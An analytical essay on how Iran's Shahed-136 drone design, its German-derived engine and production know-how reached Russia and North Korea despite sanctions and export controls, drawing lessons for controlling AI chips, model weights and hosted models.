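# The spread of Iranian drones to Russia and North Korea as a precedent for controlling AI

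## The drone, the controls and the parts of AI that can be controlled

The Shahed-136 is a long-range attack drone that Iran designed and that Russia has fired at Ukraine since 2022. Russia first imported it, then set up a factory to build it, and in September 2026 a group of eleven governments reported that North Koreans were making drones in Russia, by some accounts many thousands of them. Russia, Iran and North Korea are sanctioned states, which means many countries bar them by law from buying military goods and much civilian technology with military uses. Drones, parts, know-how and workers still moved between them.

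To keep advanced AI chips and models away from rivals, governments use many of the legal tools they use against the drone, so the drone's history may indicate how well those tools will work for AI. Most of the evidence on AI concerns China, which faces narrower restrictions than Iran, Russia and North Korea and has its own chip makers and AI laboratories. Findings about China therefore do not automatically apply to Iran or North Korea.

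### The drone and its route from Iran

The drone flies only once. Its crew enters the target's coordinates before launch, and it steers towards them using satellite navigation and inertial sensors, which track its own movements, then explodes on impact. For this reason, the Open Source Munitions Portal (OSMP) calls it a "pseudo-missile". *Shahed-131 and 136*, a reference work from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives its length as about 3.5 metres, its weight as some 200 kilograms and its speed as roughly 180 kilometres an hour. Estimates of its range run from 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres. CSIS gives a payload of 20 to 50 kilograms, while the former CIA official Amy McAuliffe, in *Russia's drone pipeline*, puts the explosive load at 40 to 50 kilograms.

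Each drone costs an estimated $20,000 to $50,000. Iran kept the price down by relying on commercially available parts, which are hard for any government to control. The original design follows a preset route and needs no AI.

Russia calls its version the Geran-2 and builds it at Alabuga, a special economic zone near Yelabuga in Tatarstan. A second Russian derivative, the Garpiya, uses parts that its makers buy directly from China. The entries below up to July 2023 follow a chronology by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP).

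- June and July 2022: two Russian delegations visit Kashan airfield in central Iran to inspect drones.
- August 2022: Iran delivers drones, and late in the month Russia fires Shahed-136s at Ukrainian troops. In one reported exchange Iran received $145 million in cash and three captured Western missiles for 160 drones, 100 of them Shahed-136s.
- November 2022: Iran and Russia reportedly sign a deal to manufacture drones in Russia.
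- July 2023: Russia begins to use its own copies in Ukraine, according to Conflict Armament Research, a group that examines recovered weapons.
- December 2023: the United States and the European Union begin to sanction companies tied to the Alabuga plant. Production had been under way since at least June, as Seltzer and Caves (2024), in *Alabuga Drone Plant*, point out.
- November 2025: Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia plans to bring about 12,000 North Korean workers to Alabuga.
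- September 2026: the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, the group of eleven governments, reports that North Koreans are making military drones there.
- November 2026: a theft case in the Yelabuga City Court exposes a North Korean's job at a major drone plant.

Russia made its first copies about thirteen months after the first Russian visit. Localisation, the step-by-step replacement of imported kits and parts with domestic production, continued for much longer.

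The evidence for the North Korean entries is thinner than for the others. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026), a study of satellite images, found new housing on a scale that fits the recruitment reports, but images cannot show who lives there, and CSIS called the nature and extent of any North Korean role unknown. The monitoring team's own report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that 15,000 to 30,000 North Koreans were working in Russia, in all trades, at the end of 2025. The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Russia taps North Korean workers to make drones under fake visas* (2026) both took from it a figure of up to 25,000 in the drone industry alone. If that is right, drone plants may employ most of the North Koreans in Russia. The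 team is not a UN body, and it relies on open sources and on information from its member governments, which are adversaries of Pyongyang and include the United States and South Korea. The court case is minor, and *Petty theft case exposes North Korean worker at key Russian drone facility* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that the accused had stolen a credit card and spent $133. It is still valuable because the evidence of where the accused worked came from a Russian courtroom rather than from those governments, though it confirms only one worker and cannot support a total.

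### Sanctions, export controls and licences

Sanctions restrict dealings with particular people, companies or places, while export controls restrict where goods, software and technology may go and for what use. Mondaq's *A primer on US sanctions and export controls* makes this distinction for American law. The Treasury runs most US sanctions, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

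The United States applied both export controls and sanctions to the Alabuga plant. In December 2023 the Commerce Department put several related companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign buyers to whom exporters may not ship controlled items without a licence. In February 2024 the Treasury froze the assets of Alabuga companies and individuals. A foreign bank that keeps dealing with a company under such a freeze risks losing its access to the American financial system. UN sanctions on North Korea also cover labour. In 2017 the Security Council barred member states from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory and required them to send home by 2019 those already doing so.

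Export controls work through licences. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), written for Congress, describes the American procedure. The exporter first looks up the product on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a reason for control, and then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the combination requires a licence, the exporter applies to the Commerce Department, which has nine days to decide, ask for more information or refer the application to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. Disagreements go up through three committees, with a limit of 90 days, and then to the President, who has no deadline. Officials can check the buyer before they grant the licence and the goods after they arrive. The European Union's system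 is similar. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* lists what an applicant must declare, including the end user, destination country and end use, and exporters must keep their records for five years.

Few sales go through this procedure. In 2019, 0.4 per cent of American exports by value, or $6.3 billion, needed a licence. The bureau reviewed 32,993 applications for physical goods, approving about 85 per cent and denying just over 1 per cent. It returned most of the others because they were incomplete or unnecessary. Fergusson and colleagues attribute the low refusal rate partly to exporters who know which sales would be refused and don't apply. Much of the system therefore depends on sellers checking their own exports. When Fergusson and colleagues wrote, the bureau's enforcement office had officers in just seven foreign countries.

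Under another provision, an exporter may contest a refusal by showing that the buyer can readily get enough of a comparable product from outside the United States. Where that is true, the control loses the exporter a sale but does little to hinder the buyer.

Export control lists cannot name every useful part. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among 35 states, members are expected to restrain exports of anything that would help a country build a missile able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Shahed-136 flies much farther than that with about a tenth of the load, and many of its components are ordinary commercial products. Catch-all controls are meant to fill such gaps by requiring a licence for an unlisted good when the exporter knows, or should suspect, that it will have a military end use. In the EU, for example, an unlisted item needs authorisation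 if its buyer intends it for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Catch-all controls cover far more goods than a list can, but they take effect only if the seller knows or suspects the military use, and a buyer can hide that from the seller.

That arrangement is diversion, in which a legally sold good reaches a forbidden user, usually through a trader in a third country. Suppose a drone plant wants a Western navigation chip. A trading company in Turkey or the United Arab Emirates orders it and states a civilian purpose. The company is not on any sanctions list, so its bank clears the payment. The exporter sees a permitted destination and a plausible customer, so either the sale needs no licence or the licence names the trader as the end user. The trader then resells the chip to an importer in Russia. Sanctions fail because the listed party is not part of the Western transaction,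 and export controls fail because the declared end use is false.

Seltzer and Caves used trade data to trace shipments to I Machine Technology, a Russian importer of precision machine tools that had shared key officials with a Taiwanese manufacturer and trader. As sanctions tightened in 2023, the importer relied more and more on shipments through China and Turkey. Sanctioning the middlemen helps only for a time. McAuliffe describes a network under the Iranian company Sahara Thunder that used shipping firms in the Emirates and India to sell Russia drones and components. After the US Treasury sanctioned the network, Iran set up new companies.

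### What a state would have to acquire

An export control has to apply to something specific, and "AI" is too broad a term for that. A state that wants AI for military or intelligence purposes could try to get any of seven things, which differ in whether they are physical, whether the holder can copy them, and whether the supplier can take them back.

| What a state could acquire | What it is | Physical, copyable or revocable |
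|---|---|---|
| Edge computer | A small, cheap computer that runs a trained model inside a device, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin | Physical; small and easy to resell |
| Data-centre AI chip | A costly processor that developers use in large numbers to train and run advanced models | Physical; hard to hide in large numbers |
| Remote access | The use of computing power over a network without possessing the chips | Revocable; the owner can cut the customer off |
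| Model weights | The numbers that training produces; whoever holds the file can run the model | Copyable; no one can reliably recall the copies |
| Access to a hosted model | Use of a model that stays on its developer's servers, through an app or programming interface | Revocable, though users keep the outputs |
| Autonomy software | Programs that let a drone navigate or pick out a target without a human link | Copyable |
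| Skilled people | Engineers and technicians, with what they know | Physical; a government can call them home, but what they taught stays behind |

Data-centre chips are the easiest of the seven to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons: large clusters of chips are detectable, their owners can stop others from using them, officials can count them, and very few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. Edge computers are much more like drone parts than data-centre chips are. They are numerous and scattered, and the four reasons apply less to them. According to the same paper, a single actor is unlikely to control most edge computers, but they probably could not train or run the most powerful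 models.

Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a leading model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest freely available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Chip controls can therefore obstruct a state that wants to train its own model, but they do much less against one that obtains finished weights. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and run it, the state can get the weights without smuggling them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, rates the release of a catastrophically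 dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of existing chips as only difficult to reverse.

A company that hosts an AI model can withdraw access to it, which drone makers could never do with a drone they had sold. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, including American and allied customers (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The cutoff took effect within days, but withdrawing access cannot recover what users have already taken. Through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, some of a hosted model's ability can pass into a model the developer does not control.

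People are the hardest of the seven to classify. Much of what a skilled worker offers is tacit knowledge, learned by doing the work and difficult to write down, so it spreads slowly and usually in person. When a company in the United States releases controlled know-how to a foreign national there, American law treats the release as a "deemed export" and may require a licence. The rule does not apply when an Iranian engineer trains a Russian one.

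### What makes a past case a precedent

Arguments from precedent are already common in this field, and they lead to different conclusions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites the American government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method, as a warning to anyone hoping to control algorithms. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that export controls work reasonably well when the object is material and traceable, and likens open weights to encryption rather than to the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Both comparisons are sound within limits, and they differ because they concern different kinds of objects.

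A past case is a precedent for a new one to the extent that the factors that decided its outcome are present again. For export controls, these are mainly the nature of the object, the number of independent suppliers, the buyer's money and skill, and the willingness of third countries to enforce the rule. The fact that drones and AI chips both have military uses is little reason to expect the same outcome. The drone record is useful because it covers many kinds of object, from crated weapons and machine tools to commercial electronics, engine documents and trained workers, and most of them have some counterpart in the table above. But the record is biased towards cases where controls failed, because investigators learn about diversion from the wreckage of drones that flew, and a purchase that was prevented leaves no wreckage.

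Five questions make the cases comparable.

1. What moved? A finished weapon gives the buyer one use, while a design or a trained workforce can give it a production line.
2. Through whom did it move? A government that ships openly to an ally calls for a different response from a trader who deceives a manufacturer.
3. How long did it take? A control that delays a buyer by two years may be worth having in a field where the technology changes every few months, and worth little where an old design still serves.
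4. What did the controls cost the buyer? Higher prices, worse parts and lost time all count, even when the goods arrive in the end.
5. What stayed scarce? In late 2024 Alabuga could make airframes for itself but still depended largely on imported electronics and machine tools. An input that the buyer still cannot make or replace after years of effort is the likeliest place for a control to hold.

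## A German drone engine copied in Iran and made in China

The Shahed-136 uses a small piston engine, the Limbach L550E, which a German family firm designed for light civilian aircraft. The four-cylinder petrol engine produces about 37 kilowatts, or 50 horsepower. Over two decades, Iran copied the engine, a Chinese group bought the firm that designed it, and Russia began buying the engine from that group's branch in the port city of Xiamen. *The Cat’s Out of the Bag*, published in December 2025 by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that studies weapons proliferation, is the fullest account. It draws on company registers, archived websites, leaked American cables and sanctions notices.

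### From smuggled engines to an Iranian copy

Iran began with conventional smuggling. In 2005 and 2006 it probably obtained as many as 34 L550E engines through front companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan. The companies falsified export licensing documents and shipped the engines through third countries in the Middle East. The US State Department believed that Iran tried again in 2007 and 2008 through a front company in the United Arab Emirates. American officials suspected that the engines were for HESA, a state-owned aircraft maker, and German authorities reportedly opened an investigation into Limbach over the earlier exports. The leaked cables show what American officials believed at the time but do not prove it.

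The evidence that Iran copied the engine is firmer. In 2010 Yousef Aboutalebi, a drone entrepreneur with links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, claimed to have reverse-engineered foreign drone engines. An archived web page shows that by March 2011 his company, Mado, was advertising a copy of the L550E as the MD550. The page doesn't show how many engines Mado could build or where it got the parts. In June 2013 Syrian rebels brought down an Iranian Ababil-3 reconnaissance drone that seemed to contain Mado's copy.

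Mado was advertising its engine nine months before the Chinese takeover of Limbach, so the takeover cannot explain how Iran got the design. At most, it explains how Iran later got large numbers of engines or engine parts.

### The sale of the company

In December 2011 the family sold the firm, Limbach Flugmotoren, to Shuide Chen, a businessman from Xiamen who lived in Germany. The following year another businessman, Congming Chen, set up Xiamen Limbach to make and distribute Limbach engines in China. In 2017 a second company he controlled, Fujian Delong Aviation Technology, bought the German firm outright and kept Shuide Chen as managing director. Company registers document all these steps.

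Mado was building its own network in China during the same years. In September 2013 the drone company Beijing Micropilot began advertising the MD550, and a month later Aboutalebi opened a trading company in Hong Kong with a local partner, Ma Jie. According to the US Treasury, a company that Ma Jie founded received hundreds of thousands of dollars from apparent front companies in Turkey, and recently spent more than $450,000 on aluminium castings and spark plug caps for engines. So Mado's network probably bought engine parts in China, but the Treasury did not trace them to Limbach.

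The Wisconsin Project says the evidence does not prove that any Limbach company sold engines or components to Mado, knowingly or not. Its case is circumstantial. Limbach's owners knew that Iran had sought the engine, and they had probably noticed the copies on sale in China. An Emirati newspaper, citing intelligence reports, wrote in 2020 that Iran was smuggling drone engine technology out of Xiamen, but it did not name a supplier. In 2024 the European Union said it suspected Xiamen Limbach of sharing the L550 design with entities involved in making Shahed-136 engines. An innocent explanation is also possible: Mado may have made more engines than Iran's forces needed and sold the surplus through Beijing Micropilot. The purchases of castings and spark plug caps make that explanation less likely but do not rule it out.

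The suspicion grew in March 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran, when a company called Xiamen Victory Technology emailed offers of L550 engines to potential Iranian customers and sent one to the researchers by mistake. In *Victory and Profit*, Caves (2026) connects the company to Xiamen Limbach through a promotional video and a registered address, but could not establish that it had completed a sale. The sender blamed an AI marketing tool for the misdirected message. He also denied exporting any engines to Iran or Russia, according to NewsDay's *China is still supplying drone factories in Iran, Russia despite U.S. sanctions*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The email is good evidence that someone was willing to sell to Iran in 2026, but it does little to show who supplied Mado ten years earlier.

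Documents record Russia's purchases of the engine. In the second half of 2023 IEMZ Kupol, a state-owned Russian arms maker, began producing the Garpiya drone with L550E engines that it bought from Xiamen Limbach through Chinese and Russian intermediaries. The United States sanctioned Xiamen Limbach in October 2024, and the EU followed in December. Reuters' *Exclusive-Chinese engines, shipped as ‘cooling units’, power Russian drones used in Ukraine* (2025) showed from invoices, contracts and transport papers that a new supplier, Beijing Xichao, then began providing the same engine. One contract specified that the shipping documents would describe the engines as "cooling units". Reuters could not determine how Beijing Xichao obtained them. Kupol made 2,000 Garpiyas in 2024 and contracted to make more than 6,000 in 2025.

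### Ownership and know-how

Smuggling accounts for the first few dozen engines. The Wisconsin Project points to foreign ownership and the transfer of know-how to explain how the engine spread in large numbers. The two are closely connected, because whoever buys a company also gets its drawings, test results, supplier contacts and engineers. An official can ask for a licence when a crate of engines crosses a border, but it is hard to stop know-how from reaching the owner's other companies. The German and Chinese branches of Limbach probably shared suppliers and production knowledge in this way, though this is an inference from the ownership and no document records the transfer.

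Owning a company does not make its knowledge easy to absorb. Caves notes that in late 2022, ten years after founding Xiamen Limbach, Congming Chen gave a speech about a university team that had worked with the company on designing and producing aircraft piston engines locally. Russia's copy of the Iranian engine suggests what a producer loses without that kind of help. *Limbach L550E*, an online encyclopaedia entry and so a weak source, cites Ukrainian experts who expected the Russian copy to fail after four or five hours, against 20 for the Iranian version. An engine with such a short life would be useless in a civilian aircraft, but it can carry a Shahed 720 to 900 kilometres on its only flight. The need for tacit knowledge therefore protects a product less when a poor copy is good enough.

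The engine attracted some official attention when someone tried to ship it to Iran, but the sale of the company did not. Limbach was small and, according to Nye and Sun in *PRC Supply Chain Ecosystem Behind Iran's Drone Campaign*, in financial trouble. Its engines were not advanced, and in the 2010s few people would have considered them sensitive exports to China. The United States and the EU did not extend their controls on Iran and Russia to many such ordinary drone components until 2023. By the time of the outright takeover in 2017, the earlier smuggling and the Iranian copies on the Chinese market were warning signs, but anyone reviewing the purchase would have had to look for them in diplomatic cables and on the websites of obscure drone companies.

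### The missing years, 2014 to 2019

Iran displayed a delta-wing attack drone resembling the Shahed-136 in December 2014, but the design then disappeared from public view until 2019. The Wisconsin Project suggests that Iran may have lacked engines or other components. A few dozen engines can keep a small fleet of reusable reconnaissance drones flying for years, but each flight of a single-use drone destroys an engine. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was using about 500 Garpiyas a month in 2025. At that rate, the 34 engines from 2005 and 2006 would have lasted two days.

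Iran was still smuggling small batches of engines in this period. A shipment of 21 engines from another German manufacturer, 3W, went to Athens in June 2015 and ended up in Iran, according to the Middle East Forum, an American think tank, citing research by Conflict Armament Research. Iran would have had less reason to smuggle them if it already had plenty of drone engines, although the 3W engine powers a different drone.

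But a shortage of L550Es cannot explain when the drone that attacked Saudi oil facilities in September 2019 appeared, because that drone was the smaller Shahed-131, which doesn't use a Limbach engine. The larger model surfaced in March 2021, when the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, displayed a copy. Mado also sold the Shahed-131's engine, so it may have been short of parts for both engines, but that is a broader claim than a shortage of one German design.

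Iran may also have had other priorities. The IISS, a London research institute, describes drones as a marginal capability that for decades received less money and political support than Iran's missiles. Interest grew in the late 2000s and early 2010s, partly because the missile force needed reconnaissance. A military that mainly wanted drones to find targets may not have ordered many single-use ones, however many engines it could get. Iran may also have spent those years developing the drone in secret. Engine supply remains a plausible part of the explanation. The 2017 takeover falls within the gap, but the timing alone does not show that it ended a shortage. Confirming the role of engine supply would require dated production records or serial numbers from Mado's engines.

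### Would the proposed remedies have worked?

The Wisconsin Project recommends three changes, and is careful not to promise that any of them would have stopped the engine.

**Controls that reach China.** To limit diversion through China, Western governments would require licences for dual-use exports to Chinese companies with common warning signs, such as a recent registration date or a single owner. Xiamen Limbach would have shown the first sign if it had tried to import engines from Germany soon after its founding in 2012. A refusal might have delayed the engine's spread, but Mado already had its copy by then, and Xiamen Limbach could still have learned to make the engine itself.

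Once production had moved to China, only China could license the exports. It has required licences for specific drone engines since September 2023, according to JURIST's *China heightens drone export regulations amid global concerns* (2023). Rules that took effect a year later covered aviation engines with more than 16 kilowatts of continuous power, according to Thomson Reuters' *China*, a trade-compliance notice. The L550E produces more than twice that, yet it still reached Kupol. European security officials told Reuters that Chinese authorities did not notice the engines because they were labelled as cooling units. Nye and Sun suspect that customs officials did not need deceiving and "merely required a formal reason not to act". Better inspections would help if the label fooled officials, but a stricter rule would change little if they were deliberately ignoring the shipments.

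China revised its export rules again in October 2026. The 16-kilowatt threshold remains, according to Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026), and exporters must tell customs who will use the goods and for what. The rules took effect on 18 November, too recently to judge their results. They do not ban sales to Russia. The commerce ministry has said it will approve applications that meet its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026), and Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026) notes that Russia could still obtain components with Beijing's approval.

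**Investment screening for ordinary manufacturers.** Governments review some foreign purchases of domestic companies and can block those that threaten security. In the United States, an interagency committee called CFIUS does this. In the EU, each member state decides, and the European Commission can only give an opinion. Croatia, Cyprus and Greece had no screening system in October 2025. The Wisconsin Project wants a review whenever a foreign buyer invests in a company that makes goods on the existing lists of parts wanted for Iranian and Russian weapons. It makes a good practical argument that officials would have less to check, because there are far fewer manufacturers than shipments.

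Screening is the only one of the three that might have prevented production in China, and only if it had worked in 2011. It might not have applied then, because the buyer lived in Germany and his nationality is unclear. Reviewers in 2017 would have had much more evidence, but by then Xiamen Limbach had existed for five years and the group may already have shared its knowledge. Blocking a sale also does not fix a company's financial trouble. If Limbach had gone bankrupt instead, a liquidator could have sold its designs and tools, and its engineers would have needed new jobs. Iran had samples and a copy before the first sale, so screening could have affected only its later supply.

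**Sanctions on parent and sister companies.** American and EU sanctions automatically extend to companies that a listed company owns, but not to its owner or the owner's other businesses. This can leave out a larger sister company, as the case of Xiamen Limbach shows. Nye and Sun found two companies in the Chinese register whose names differ by a single character. The older one, founded in 2012, created the newer one in 2021 and transferred it to Fujian Delong in October 2022. The American sanctions notice, from the Treasury office OFAC (2024), gives the 2012 founding date. The older company reported no employees and no active patents for 2024, while the newer one had 63 employees and 107 patents and was building a new engine plant.

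Nye and Sun treat the transfer as a deliberate attempt to escape sanctions, but there is some doubt about that because it came about a year before Kupol's direct purchases and two years before the American listing. Either way, the sanctions did not cover the working factory. Congming Chen, who controls both companies, was still unsanctioned in March 2026. Fujian Delong had also set up another company, Xi'an Limbach, shortly before the 2024 sanctions.

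Listing the whole group would have closed these gaps, but by 2024 it could no longer have stopped the spread. Xiamen Limbach presumably knew how to make the engine, and Iran may have been able to build it without help. Small Chinese suppliers rarely deal in dollars and have little to fear from American sanctions. Former officials told the Wall Street Journal that the aim was to raise costs because the United States could not fully stop the trade. Wider sanctions also have drawbacks. Sanctions on Fujian Delong would automatically apply to its German subsidiary unless a government first forced a sale. China may also retaliate. In July 2026 it put 14 European organisations on its control list after the EU had sanctioned 14 Chinese and Hong Kong ones, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*. Some manufacturers are not on the sanctions lists at all. Ukraine identified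 a jet engine by the Chinese company Telefly in a Russian drone in September 2025, but 14 months later the manufacturer was not on any American, EU, British or Ukrainian sanctions list, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine listed a Chinese Telefly jet engine in a Russian drone*.

### Buying know-how in AI

As the Limbach case suggests, a state can probably get AI know-how past controls on goods by buying a company. The buyer of an AI developer would get model weights and training code as well as engineers. A small company that writes navigation software for farm drones might change hands as quietly as Limbach did, but a leading laboratory is unlikely to, because American screening already gives priority to AI and advanced microelectronics. Governments can also intervene after a sale, but they may not persist. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia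 because of concerns about its Chinese parent, then suspended the order in November after China and the United States reached a trade deal. Both cases involve Chinese buyers, who can acquire Western companies openly, whereas Iran, Russia and North Korea would usually need someone else to own the company for them. The Limbach case is much weaker evidence about whether hiring a company's staff would also work, because neither the Wisconsin Project nor Nye and Sun follow individual engineers from Germany to Xiamen. Investment screening would not catch hiring in any case, because an engineer can take a job abroad without any change in the company's ownership.

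## The Russian factory built on an Iranian licence

Iran passed its drone know-how to Russia by contract, whereas Limbach's engine know-how reached China through the sale of a company. In November 2022 engineers from Alabuga JSC, the regional state company that runs the Alabuga zone, spent ten days visiting Iranian drone plants and reached a first agreement. Under it, Russia would build 2,400 Shahed-136s a year, do at least 90 per cent of the production itself, and have 6,000 drones within two and a half years.

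These terms are known from leaked documents. Someone who worked on the Russian project and opposed the invasion of Ukraine gave the Washington Post files from the winter of 2022 to the spring of 2023. The Press Herald reprinted the resulting investigation in August 2023. Six months later, hackers calling themselves Prana Network published emails and contracts from Sahara Thunder, the Iranian front company that negotiated the sale. *Airborne Axis* is the main study of the hacked material. It was published by C4ADS, an American non-profit group that investigates illicit trade. C4ADS does not vouch for the files and could not establish who was behind the hack. But the two leaks came from opposite sides of the deal and agree on the number of drones and roughly on the deadline. The internal parts found in wreckage in Ukraine also change from one production series to the next, as they would if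 Russia was taking over production.

### What Iran sold

Sahara Thunder was a private company in Tehran that shipped oil and bought military equipment. Some of its current and former directors also sat on the boards of Iranian defence companies, including a drone-parts maker under American sanctions. The US Treasury called Sahara Thunder the main front company for the Iranian defence ministry's drone sales to Russia, and sanctioned it in April 2024. By then, 17 months after the first agreement, Sahara Thunder had already delivered much of what Russia needed. After the sanctions, the company changed its name, and a year later it was in liquidation.

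According to C4ADS, Iran agreed to provide:

- 6,000 drone kits;
- blueprints, technology and source code for several components, including the engine, the avionics, the launch rocket and the warhead;
- 600,000 hours of training, half of it in Iran and half at Alabuga.

The training amounts to 600,000 hours, or 300 years of one person's time at 2,000 hours per working year. By the end of spring 2023, about 200 Alabuga employees and 100 students had trained at Iranian plants, according to the Washington Post's source and documents. The employees included managers, engineers and manual workers. Alabuga also sent Central Asian employees from low-level jobs because they spoke a language close to Farsi. Under the plan, which treated assembly as tacit knowledge, these employees were to watch the work, interpret for the others and learn to build the drones themselves.

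The engine worried the Russians most. A senior engineer at Alabuga drew up more than 120 questions for Iran and called a sample of the engine "the most important point". The engineer wanted two samples, one for chemical analysis and one for comparative tests. Copying a sample is slow, but Iran also shared what it knew about making the engine. In early 2023, Alabuga specialists visited the factory of Mado, the Iranian company that had copied the German engine. *Imagery Update* (Albright and Faragasso, 2024), a satellite study from the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that they returned with detailed plans, lists of materials and equipment, and advice on manufacturing. The Institute is a Washington research group led by David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector, and has analysed the Alabuga documents since 2023. Iran also explained how to make the drone's circuit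 boards and listed the machines needed.

With the licence, Alabuga reportedly also gained access to Iran's suppliers in China, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, as Seltzer and Caves note. Russia had come under heavy sanctions only in 2022, so the contacts Iran had built up over decades may have been as valuable as some of the drawings.

### The price and how Russia paid it

Press reports on the hacked files put Iran's opening price at about $375,000 a drone. The price fell to about $290,000 each for an order of 2,000 drones and $193,000 each for 6,000. Iran has said the drone costs $30,000 to $50,000 to make, so even the lowest price was about four times the top of that range. C4ADS thinks the unit prices probably also covered some of the training, licences and infrastructure.

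Published totals for the deal range from $1.7 billion to more than $2 billion, mostly because they measure different things.

- **$1.75 billion**, or 108.5 billion roubles, is the contract price for the technology, equipment, source code and 6,000 drones. The $1.7 billion that Seltzer and Caves give appears to be the same sum, rounded. At $193,000 each the drones account for about $1.16 billion of it, which leaves nearly $600 million for the rest.
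- **More than $2 billion**, or 151 billion roubles, is an estimate by the project's chief manager in February 2023. It covered parts of the whole project, and more than half of it was to go to Iran. The difference from the contract price is probably Russian spending at home.
- **$783 million**, or 48 billion roubles, is only Alabuga's initial investment. Three quarters of that was an advance to Iran, and the rest was for buildings.

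The hacked files do not show how much of the contract price Iran received, because they do not contain a full set of receipts. Iran wanted dollars or gold because the rouble was unstable, and Alabuga paid partly in gold bars and partly by bank transfers in Emirati dirhams through a trading company in the Emirates. One delivery form from March 2023 records about 1.8 tonnes of gold, worth $104 million, or 6 per cent of the contract price. A Western intelligence official later told CNN that Sahara Thunder and others in Iran had complained of missed payments, but CNN could not verify this.

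Neither side needed Western banks or exporters for the central transaction. A Russian shipping company with ties to the defence ministry took 50 containers across the Caspian Sea from an Iranian port to a Russian one, so the cargo did not have to pass through a third country where customs officers might have stopped it.

### The three phases

The production plan had three phases, which FDD's Long War Journal (2023) described using the Institute's analysis of the leaked documents. *Alabuga's Shahed 136 (Geran 2) Warheads* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) is the source for the details on warheads and other components.

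| Phase | Planned dates | What Iran supplied | What Alabuga did | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassembly | January to July 2023 | Complete drones in pieces | Put them back together | 600 |
| Own airframes | May 2023 to February 2024 | Engines, electronics and warheads | Made airframes and assembled the drones | 1,332 |
| Own production | To September 2025 | Little | Made or bought the engine and other internal parts | 4,068 |

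Workers could practise final assembly on finished Iranian drones before they had to fit Iranian parts into a Russian airframe, and they would have built more than 1,900 drones before they depended on a Russian engine. Each phase also gave the Russian army drones to fire before the factory was complete. The phases overlapped, which saved time.

The table is hard to reconcile with the 6,000 kits in the November 2022 agreement, because Iran was to supply complete drones for only the first 600 and the main components for about 1,350 more. The parties may have changed the deal over the winter, or "kit" may have had a looser meaning in the earlier text, so it is unclear exactly what Russia was buying for $193,000.

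### A poor start

About a quarter of the drones that Iran sent to Alabuga arrived damaged. In one delivery in February 2023, 12 did not work, and one of those was beyond repair because someone had dropped it. The Russians had neither the spare parts nor the skill to fix them. Iran also insisted on supplying some of the smaller Shahed-131s, which Alabuga did not want.

Russia caused other problems itself. Nobody at Alabuga had prepared for the first shipments. Staff had trucks but no forklift for the crates, and when they found one, nobody was qualified to drive it. They unpacked the drones and tried to reassemble them on the floor of a nearly empty warehouse. Managers then bought tables and spent a week photographing staged assembly work for the defence ministry.

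By February the project was 37 days late. Managers blamed the ministry's bureaucracy and Iran, which had not provided all the technical documents. Alabuga's technicians proposed taking apart a drone that the Russian military already had and drawing up the missing documents themselves. Their managers refused because they feared the ministry would see it as an admission of failure. Most of this comes from one insider, who had turned against the project, but the files also record the delay and broken drones.

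Alabuga could not find enough workers. It planned three shifts of 810 people and lacked specialists in fields such as electronic warfare. It raised salaries, took passports from skilled staff so they could not leave, and put students on the production line. *Youth Exploited for Military Drone Production at the Alabuga Special Economic Zone* (Faragasso and Albright, 2024) describes an acute labour shortage and the recruitment of foreigners under false pretences. North Korean workers became involved later.

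The hardest shortage to fix was in electronics. Russia made four of the drone's 130 electronic components. Western companies, most of them American, made more than 90 per cent of the chips and electrical parts, and Iran's licence could not change that because Iran did not make them either.

In August 2023 the Institute's researchers thought Alabuga had made airframes for no more than about 300 drones and was unlikely to deliver 6,000 on time. That was a reasonable reading of the documents, but they covered only the factory's first few months, before it had learned from most of its mistakes.

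### Output against the plan

A year later the Institute had changed its assessment. *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones* (Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso, 2024) estimated that Alabuga had supplied about 4,500 drones by late April 2024 and more than 6,000 by the end of August, a year ahead of the deadline.

The researchers estimated production from the number of drones that Russia launched. The Ukrainian Air Force counted about 4,000 up to the end of 2023. The researchers subtracted 1,100 that Iran sent directly to the Russian army and 600 that Alabuga only reassembled. This left 2,300 drones with Russian airframes in nine months, or 256 a month against a planned 148. In the first eight months of 2024, the average was 444 a month against a planned 226.

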